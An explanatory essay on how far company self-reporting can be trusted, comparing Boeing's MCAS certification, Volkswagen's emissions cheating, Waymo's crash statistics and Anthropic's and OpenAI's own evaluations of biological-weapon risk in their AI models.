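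Hours after Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March after another false sensor reading, killing 157.

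### What the investigators found

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood the MCAS software. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were adequately independent. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA had relied on Boeing to point out which changes were significant.

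The FAA also commissioned a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, which published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019) reports that the panel found the documents sent to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel also criticised the FAA's "limited involvement" and the "undue pressures" on delegated staff.

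In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. The committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" but acknowledged that not every failure to pass on information broke FAA rules. For instance, Boeing had no duty to share the 10-second simulator result.

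DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) records that the company later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation. A penalty after a crash can punish concealment, but it wouldn't have helped an FAA engineer in 2016 who didn't know what information to ask for.

### Reform and the return of delegation

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Makers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the plane's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. This requirement would have covered MCAS. The FAA can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the maker's assumptions about how people will behave, such as the four-second reaction. The FAA also approves authorized representatives.

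The law prohibits interfering with their work and lets the FAA impose larger fines for it, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had just agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two earlier cases, which included allegations of undue pressure.

While recertifying the MAX, the FAA made the decisions about design changes itself instead of delegating them, HSToday reports. The Senate Commerce Committee nevertheless found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. FAA employees ran the tests, but the result still mattered a great deal to Boeing.

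The FAA has since expanded delegation again. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Each certificate confirms that one finished plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly. A 2023 attempt to return this power to Boeing was based on little evidence, according to View from the Wing. The inspector general found that the FAA had used no objective criteria and that the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. Then in January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight.

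The next attempt had better evidence. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks, as FAA (2025) announced. FAA (2026) reports that both sets of inspections produced comparable findings on production quality over eight months, and the agency let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July 2026. Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the weeks, so its inspectors may have been unusually careful. The comparison is still far more informative than three inspections about whether Boeing builds planes to the approved design, but it doesn't show whether Boeing should judge a new design like MCAS.

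Defenders of delegation can also point to aviation's overall safety record. The FAA has delegated work for decades, and the inspector general's office, which has criticized the agency, says it has "historically maintained an excellent safety record". This is evidence against the idea that work done by a company's employees is always worthless. It is weaker evidence that delegation makes flying safer, because pilot training, maintenance and public crash investigations also contribute, and nobody has run a comparable system without delegation.

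### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and cut exhaust pollution during them, as Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* explains. US carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards, but for emissions they need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA relied heavily on standard laboratory tests, which Volkswagen's cars passed.

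The people who found the problem had hoped to show that the cars were clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. It wanted to use diesels sold in America to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. It asked for proposals in November 2012 and hired a team at West Virginia University. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,387.

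Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested two Volkswagens and a BMW for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), using portable equipment that measured the exhaust as the cars drove. They followed set routes in California and took one car nearly 4,000 kilometres on a trip between California and Washington State. They also ran the two Volkswagens on rollers in the California air regulator's laboratory, where both met the standard for nitrogen oxides.

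On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded that standard by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen's emissions testing defeat device in 2014* reports that the BMW's average emissions were at or below the standard. The BMW's result made it harder to blame the equipment or to argue that no diesel could meet the standard outside a laboratory.

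The team had no access to Volkswagen's software and couldn't prove why the cars behaved this way. A high reading on the road isn't proof of fraud. ICCT (2014) assembled data from 97 trips by 15 modern diesels and found that nitrogen oxide emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. Some of that excess arose without cheating, because real driving was more demanding than the test.

The researchers presented their results publicly in spring 2014, with the EPA present, and submitted the final report that May. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and began a voluntary recall in December 2014. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the company admitted what it had done only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. It did so on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the final report.

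By then the fraud had lasted for years. The US case covered about half a million cars sold from 2009 onward, according to the ICCT, and the worldwide recall reached 11 million. Regulators also had a precedent from 1998, when researchers at the same university helped expose similar devices in Caterpillar and Cummins truck engines.

### What separates the cases

Outsiders could test Volkswagen's emissions with a car, a road and a modest grant, because the company couldn't control the exhaust of cars it had already sold. Nobody outside Boeing and the FAA could have tested the MCAS software in the same way before the 737 MAX entered service, and afterwards an airline could have done so only if it knew the software existed. Drugs fall between these two cases. Anyone can measure what is in a pill, but finding out whether it prevents heart attacks may take thousands of patients and several years,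 so outsiders depend on the company's records or a very expensive new trial.

The emissions researchers could also compare their readings with a limit the government had already set. Similarly, researchers running a registered trial have to choose its main outcome before they see the results. The verdict on MCAS, by contrast, depended on how fast Boeing assumed a surprised pilot would react. Boeing could change it by choosing four seconds instead of ten, and the FAA's certification engineers never reviewed the document that showed how much the choice mattered.

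Legal power helped only where the regulator knew enough to use it. The FDA can refuse a drug after rerunning the company's analysis, and the EPA could withhold approval of Volkswagen's next models once it had the road test results. The FAA could have refused the MAX, but it learned about the plane largely from Boeing employees, who decided which facts to pass on. A right to request documents would not have been enough by itself, since an FAA engineer who has never heard of a redesign won't request the file on it. The 2020 law's duty to volunteer information suits this problem better.

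Self-declaration is easier to defend when failures show up quickly and the company can fix them. An overpolluting car shows excess emissions on its first long drive, and its maker can recall it, although the pollution has already done some harm. MCAS worked normally until a sensor failed, so months of uneventful flights were little evidence that it was safe. Checks after sale also have to be hard to predict. Volkswagen's software cheated the official tests because they were all much alike, but it didn't hide the emissions that a graduate student measured on a drive to Seattle.

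The same company can meet these conditions for one claim but not for another. Boeing's inspectors certify many nearly identical planes against a fixed design, and the FAA can inspect next week's plane to see whether the inspectors' standards have slipped. A new flight-control system is a single case that relies on assumptions nobody has yet tested in service, and there is no second set of inspections to compare with the company's answer.

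## How far can Waymo's crash record be trusted?

Waymo's driverless taxis crash on public streets, where other drivers, police officers and insurers can see what happened. Outsiders therefore have more evidence than the FAA's engineers had when Boeing made MCAS more powerful. But Waymo writes the crash reports and counts the miles, and its employees have written many of the best-known studies of its safety. The company's main claim is that its taxis have 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have over the same distance. Outsiders can now check most of the steps behind that number, but not the mileage.

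### How Waymo gets its numbers

Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers requires a crash count and a mileage for each. Waymo's crash count comes from reports it must file with NHTSA, but its mileage comes from its own records, which no federal rule requires it to publish. Waymo says it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Quartz put the total through March at a little over 220 million.

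The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and state estimates of how far people drive. Waymo leaves out freeways and large vehicles, because the comparison covers passenger cars on surface streets. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since dense areas tend to have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of them to the police.

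Waymo publishes the percentage differences and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts below follow from those.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |

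The correction for unreported crashes favors Waymo, but Waymo's injury crash rate is much lower than the human rate even without it. The human rate would drop from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, and its rate for those is also 82% lower than the human rate.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. If a Waymo taxi brakes for a plastic bag, a van hits it from behind, and the van's driver reports an injury, the crash counts against Waymo. Front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes. Its rate for these crashes is only 48% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 96% lower for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

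Waymo's crash record leaves out crashes in which nothing touched a Waymo vehicle. If a Waymo taxi stopped short and two cars behind it hit each other, the crash wouldn't count. Police databases also omit vehicles that weren't hit, so the same rule applies to Waymo and human drivers, but it could hide a kind of harm that driverless cars cause more often than people do.

The 95% figure is based on about three Waymo crashes. Luck is unlikely to explain such a low count, since a fleet that averaged nine would rarely have as few as three. Even nine would be 84% below the human figure. Missing records could matter more. Waymo requests the police report when someone alleges a serious injury, and it marks the case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication. If five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 86%.

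Waymo has also said that its taxis are "more than 10 times safer" than the average human driver, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. The multiple depends on the type of crash. On the current figures, human drivers have about 19 times as many serious crashes per mile as Waymo's taxis, and between five and six times as many injury crashes.

### Who did the research

Waymo's main published study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorts crashes into eleven types. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and none of the eleven types was significantly more frequent. *Where ADS Crashes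 Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier paper on 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

Kristofer Kusano, the lead author of both papers, is a senior staff researcher at Waymo, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). Waymo also supplied the mileage, which journal reviewers had no way to check.

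Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, have also studied insurance claims by people who say a vehicle injured them or damaged their property. In 3.8 million miles of driving, Waymo had no injury claims and 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers. A later study of about 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared only with people driving 2018 to 2021 models, Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

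These studies are a useful check on the crash reports because the other party decides whether to make a claim, so Waymo can't lower the number of claims by leaving a crash out of its report to NHTSA. But the claim rate still depends on Waymo's mileage figures, and Waymo helped produce both studies.

Waymo designs its comparisons to follow the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, which sets out good practice for comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that researchers following the checklist should match crash definitions and mileage and account for location, road type and operating conditions. In an appendix to its 56.7-million-mile study, Waymo reports how well the study followed the checklist.

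Kusano and two of his co-authors on Waymo's crash papers, John Scanlon and Trent Victor, helped write the checklist. So did Eric Teoh and David Kidd of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), who later led the main outside study of Waymo's crashes. The advice is sensible and public, and because Waymo's staff signed it, the company would find it harder to switch quietly to a more flattering method. But Waymo's compliance with a checklist its own staff helped write is weak evidence of independence.

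### The Insurance Institute's study

*Driving Automation Research Program* (Teoh, 2019) states that the Insurance Institute is a nonprofit wholly supported by auto insurers. Insurers pay for crashes, so they have good reason to want an accurate crash rate. But the institute has some connection with Waymo beyond the checklist. Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer praising the company's transparency, under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

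*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. The institute released the study as a preprint in July 2026, after submitting it to a journal. Removing duplicates from the initial 1,692 records left 977 incidents. The study then excluded 239 that took place off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a vehicle running over small debris or being struck by a parking gate. It also excluded two reports that lacked a usable narrative, which left 736 crashes.

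For each crash, three authors judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the vehicle had carried no expensive sensors or company name. If no two of them agreed, they discussed the case until at least two did. They automatically counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but they usually didn't count one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

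They judged 80 crashes police-reportable and 79 possibly so, and combined the two groups. These 159 crashes were 22% of the sample. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of them, 64 with no human driver. The cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles in the period, so their driverless crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with humans |
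|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Rates are crashes per million miles. The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin figure means little because one fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate there about half the human rate.

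Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, based on 14 crashes. Nobody died in another seven crashes, but their reports don't include injury severity. Counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers lowers the reduction to about 75%.

The institute controlled some steps of this study, but for others it relied on Waymo or on government records.

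| Step | Who did it or supplied the data |
|---|---|
| Paying for the study and publishing it | Insurance Institute |
| Describing each Waymo crash | Waymo, in its reports to NHTSA |
| Judging which crashes were serious enough | Insurance Institute |
| Counting Waymo's miles | Waymo |
| Counting human drivers' crashes | State databases of police reports |
| Counting human drivers' miles | Federal Highway Administration |

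Somebody outside Waymo judged which crashes to count, and that mattered a great deal. Before the minor crashes were removed, the sample had 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the human rate. Removing them made Waymo's rate 68% lower than the human rate. It was fair to remove them, since people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper, but few readers would have accepted the result if Waymo had chosen which crashes to remove.

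Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgments were subjective, so they looked for signs that the police had been involved. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had called police-reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 82 of them. Using 82 crashes instead of 64 would still leave Waymo's rate about 60% below the human rate.

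### How wrong would the data have to be?

Waymo recorded 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million. Human drivers, at about 4 per million, would have had about 200 over the same distance. To erase the difference, Waymo would need to have left out about 136 crashes serious enough to count.

That calculation ignores how the miles were split among cities. Phoenix supplied more than half of Waymo's miles but less than half of the human ones, while Los Angeles supplied a far larger share of the human miles than of Waymo's. At each area's human crash rate, Waymo's miles would have produced 192 crashes. Waymo's crash rate would therefore match the human one if 128 crashes were missing from its record, fewer than the earlier calculation required. The rates would also match if Waymo had overstated its mileage threefold and its cars had driven only about 17 million miles.

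It seems unlikely that Waymo hid twice as many serious crashes as it reported, or that it reported three times its true mileage. It would have had to hide the crashes despite NHTSA's cross-checks and fines, and most of them would have involved another driver with a damaged car and an insurance company. Waymo also says its sensors detect crashes that a human driver might not report. Outsiders would find it harder to notice false mileage, but tripling it would probably require several employees to keep quiet.

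Smaller errors are much more plausible. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 20%, the overall reduction would be 62% instead of 68%, and nobody outside the company could tell. Errors in the crash count and the mileage also compound. If Waymo had left out a third of its serious crashes and overstated its miles by half, its true rate would be only 29% below the human rate. No evidence suggests that it did either.

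The San Francisco result is more fragile. Human drivers would have had about 38 crashes over the distance Waymo drove, so 13 crashes missing from Waymo's record would erase the difference. But the human rate covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the denser city. If people crash more per mile in the city than in the region as a whole, the 35% figure understates Waymo's advantage.

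Waymo corrects for location and reports a far larger advantage in San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes. Its benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the institute's regional rate of 1.28. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the institute's rate only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to dense streets, although the two studies also cover different years. Against a human rate of 1.9, Waymo's current injury crash rate in San Francisco would be about 64% lower. Waymo does better under either benchmark, but how much better depends heavily on which streets the human drivers use.

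*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types. If driverless cars avoid intersection crashes especially well, those crashes should make up a smaller share of their total, and the study's results agree in direction with Waymo's. But this method can't detect exaggerated mileage, because tripling the reported miles would change every crash rate without changing the mix.

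### The critics' case

Critics object that much of the evidence comes from Waymo. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, points out that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research on the company's website. Waymo replied that journals had reviewed the papers and that researchers can get the raw data. The institute's study has since partly addressed the objection.

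Waymo lets anyone download its mileage by area, a list of its crashes with their NHTSA report numbers, and the data it uses to adjust for location. The list gives the day and place of each crash, which NHTSA's public file leaves out. A reader can use these files to recalculate every percentage on Waymo's website. But the files don't include camera footage or trip records, so the reader can't confirm that a taxi drove a listed mile, or watch a crash to see whether Waymo classified it correctly.

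Fatal crashes are too rare to support a firm conclusion. In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would include about six. Waymo's cars were involved in two known fatal crashes during the period its figures cover. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that in January 2025, a person driving a Tesla caused a pileup in San Francisco that hit an empty Waymo and killed a 27-year-old man. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo. The Waymo doesn't appear to have been at fault in either crash. If these were the only two, the record would look good, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

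Waymo's record also comes from limited roads and mild weather. The company had no permission to drive on freeways around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles until November 2025, according to Gizmodo, while about a quarter of human driving takes place on highways. Waymo answers that its benchmark also leaves out freeways. This makes the comparison fair for surface streets, but it doesn't show how the taxis will do at 70 miles an hour. The five cities also get little snow, and the company is now introducing a taxi equipped for snowy roads.

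Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos in their study had nobody inside when they crashed. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so its crashes can cause fewer injuries even if it drives no better. A known or possible injury occurred in 19% of the empty taxis' crashes, compared with 45% of the occupied taxis' crashes. If all 64 crashes had involved injuries as often as the occupied ones did, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag and injury results are similar. That is a good answer, but the empty taxis probably still make the injury figure look somewhat better than it should.

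The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This benchmark is useful to a city deciding whether to welcome the taxis, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful friend needs a different comparison. Teoh and colleagues also caution that crashing less often than people do doesn't by itself make a system safe.

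Some studies suggest that driverless cars do worse than human drivers in particular conditions. Gizmodo describes one that matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles generally did better, but their risk was 5.25 times as high at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning. Waymo replied that its taxis operate around the clock in all weather. That doesn't address the finding, because a fleet can have a good average rate while doing badly at dusk. The company says it lacks data on human drivers' mileage by time of day, which it would need to make the comparison itself.

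Waymo also combines the records of all its software versions. Splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyze, and most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast. But the combined record can't show whether a recent update made the taxis less safe. Waymo uses its own safety framework and safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough, then uses crash data to check that the process worked. So even if outsiders accept every number in the crash record, Waymo still certifies its own software when it releases a new version.

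### Companies that disclosed less

Teoh and colleagues could calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company chose to publish its driverless mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate how often their vehicles crash per mile.

Cruise, which General Motors owned, also failed to give regulators a full account of a serious crash. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. In 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order, a settlement that binds a company to agreed terms, over the incomplete report. Teoh and colleagues say the crash damaged public confidence enough to shut down Cruise's program. The damage from the incomplete report is hard to separate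 from the damage from the crash itself, but the case shows that a required report can leave out something important.

Even detailed crash reports are hard to interpret without mileage. The institute judged 35% of Cruise's crashes serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's cars may have had worse crashes, or the company may have reported fewer of its minor ones, which would also raise the serious share. Location may also explain some of the difference, since Cruise's driverless crashes were mostly in San Francisco, while nearly half of Waymo's were in Phoenix. Knowing each company's crashes per mile would have helped to choose between these explanations.

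State regulators have sometimes required companies to report their mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage reported to California's utilities regulator to calculate crash rates for Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco. The figures still came from the companies and covered only about one million driverless miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise. But Cruise might not have disclosed its mileage without the state rule.

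*L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Tesla launched its driverless Cybercab in Austin in September 2026, and that federal regulators opened an investigation into whether Tesla properly certified that the car meets federal vehicle standards. Even if Tesla is cleared, passengers won't know how often its driverless cars crash. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has had 18 crashes in California this year. Whether that is a good or poor record depends on whether its cars drove closer to ten million miles or one million.

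Redactions can also prevent outsiders from repeating the institute's work. Teoh and colleagues had to read the description of each crash to judge how serious it was. Nearly all the descriptions had something blacked out, and companies had redacted some entirely. If a company publishes no mileage and redacts its crash descriptions, outsiders can't calculate its crash rate or fairly count its serious crashes.

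### Federal reporting after 2025

Crash trends have been harder to interpret since June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report many minor crashes. Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six this year, according to the Los Angeles Times. Better driving probably explains some of that drop, but the new rule explains some too. The institute considered 78% of the crashes in its sample, all from before the change, too minor for a police report. If the new rule had removed the same share, it alone could have cut the rate from 57 to about 12.

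The raw totals can also make Waymo's taxis look more dangerous than they are. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, as it put more taxis on the road. This year's total had reached 186 by early October, but more than 80% of those crashes caused no apparent injury, and the taxi was standing still in 82 of them.

The new rule may also affect Waymo's injury figures. Waymo says the order requires it to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, but NHTSA's criteria appear narrower. The order may no longer require a report if, for example, a van bumps a stationary taxi, the passenger complains of a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, and the damage is below $1,000. If Waymo stopped reporting such crashes, its injury rate would fall without anyone being safer. Its airbag figures wouldn't change, because it must still report crashes in which an airbag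 deploys.

IIHS sees some benefit in the higher threshold, which should spare researchers from reading hundreds of reports about scrapes. But in a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) said it was unclear whether the resulting data matched police-reported crashes. It asked the agency to require every fleet to report monthly mileage by location and to ban companies from redacting entire crash descriptions. It also questioned why companies redact road names that other federal crash databases include.

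Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements, according to Axios. It has an interest in them, since it already publishes its mileage and its competitors would have to do the same. The industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but the legislation has stalled in Congress. NHTSA has so far declined to collect mileage under its order.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* argues that requiring companies to report mileage wouldn't settle every dispute about benchmarks. Researchers would still have to match the roads, locations and driving conditions. But they could calculate crash rates for Tesla and Zoox, which they can't do now, and a company that exaggerated its miles would be filing a false report with a federal agency. The companies would still be counting their own miles, so NHTSA would also need to check a sample of the reported mileage against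 the vehicles' odometers.

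## What do AI companies control when they report on their own models?

Evidence on whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon usually starts with a test on the developer's own computers. The developer has also decided what result would count as dangerous. No police officer or insurer observes the test, whereas most of the evidence on Waymo's safety starts with a crash on a public street.

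Leading AI companies write these definitions into safety frameworks, their published policies for handling severe risks. Each framework sets thresholds, the levels of capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The company also picks the tests, judges the results, decides whether to release the model, and explains the decision in a system card.

### One finding, step by step

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Both thresholds come from Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

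A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can stand in for the world's few leading experts, whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-funded team could use such a model to design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of these experts.

Readers have to trust Anthropic more on the CB-2 half of the finding than on the CB-1 half. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses the CB-1 threshold, so it assumes that its strongest models do and protects them accordingly. Outsiders have little reason to doubt a company that assumes the worst about its own product. The CB-2 half is a claim that the model lacks a capability, and its value depends on how hard Anthropic looked for that capability.

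Anthropic based that conclusion largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the tests in more detail.

Outside specialists helped build many of the tests Anthropic used. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop two long virology tasks, and Dyno Therapeutics provided a problem in designing RNA sequences that 57 people had already attempted. Anthropic chose which tests to use and ran most of its evaluations in-house. It treats a score above 0.80 on the virology tasks as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, which supported treating it as a CB-1 model.

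The CB-2 judgment relied more on opinion. Experts in biological and chemical defense worked through weapon scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. With so few chemists and such different scores, choosing a different chemist in place of one of them could have noticeably changed the chemistry result.

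Another exercise produced contrary evidence. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best of the other three outscored one specialist team on every measure, and the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group, its partner in the exercise, that the nonspecialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

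The exercise makes the model sound a lot like a substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because the model produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. That decision is defensible, since writing a plan to protect a crop is much easier than carrying out a weapon project from start to finish, and the specialists noticed a trade-off that the model had missed. But no single score determines whether a model belongs below CB-2, and an evaluator with no model to launch might have given the exercise more weight.

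The finished model refuses many weapon-related questions, so the experts generally tested an earlier version that hadn't been trained to refuse them. Anthropic notes that some of the weaknesses may be more pronounced in the earlier version, although it saw some of them in the finished model too. If they are more pronounced, the tests made the finished model look less capable than it is.

### Where an outsider could check

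The table covers the Opus 5.5 finding and the Mythos 5.1 tests behind it.

| Step | Who did it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Defining CB-1 and CB-2 | Anthropic | The wording, and changes to it |
| Building the tests | Anthropic and outside specialists | General descriptions |
| Running the tests | Mostly Anthropic | Very little |
| Rating the model's help with weapons | Experts working with Anthropic | The scores, without the full scenarios |
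| Weighing the results | Anthropic | The reasons it gives |
| Choosing safeguards and releasing | Anthropic | How the public model responds |

Outsiders can't repeat the expert tests because the public version's safeguards block the relevant questions. Anthropic also has a good reason to keep the scenarios private, since they describe how to cause mass deaths.

Some of what a company publishes about its own models is still useful. Anthropic recently updated a virology quiz and published the scores from both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and a reader can see why, since both models scored far above the human expert average of 0.221. The company also plans to drop a test of whether a model can get around the screening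 that DNA suppliers use, because it doubts that a high score means the design would work in a living cell. A company could drop a test because it expects its model to fail, so it matters that Anthropic gave its reason and still reported the result.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research before the model was released. Its evaluation therefore provides no check on the biological finding. METR (2026) also cautions that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold, and Anthropic could edit the summary before publication.

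Anyone checking that finding would do better to start with an earlier model, because Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, which it had compared with Mythos 5. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that model to be below CB-2 as well, but conceded that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If the June judgment was wrong, the September one probably is too, however carefully Anthropic made the later comparisons.

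The safeguards limit the damage such a mistake could do. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier public models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, even though it had judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2. But Anthropic can change safeguards after a release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to stop blocking harmless requests, while still barring riskier work in fields such as virology. Readers therefore can't learn from a launch-day system card what the safeguards will allow two months later.

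OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, controls the same steps. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company defines its own risk tiers, uses "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached one, and decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. As a precaution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

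### Claude as a judge of Claude

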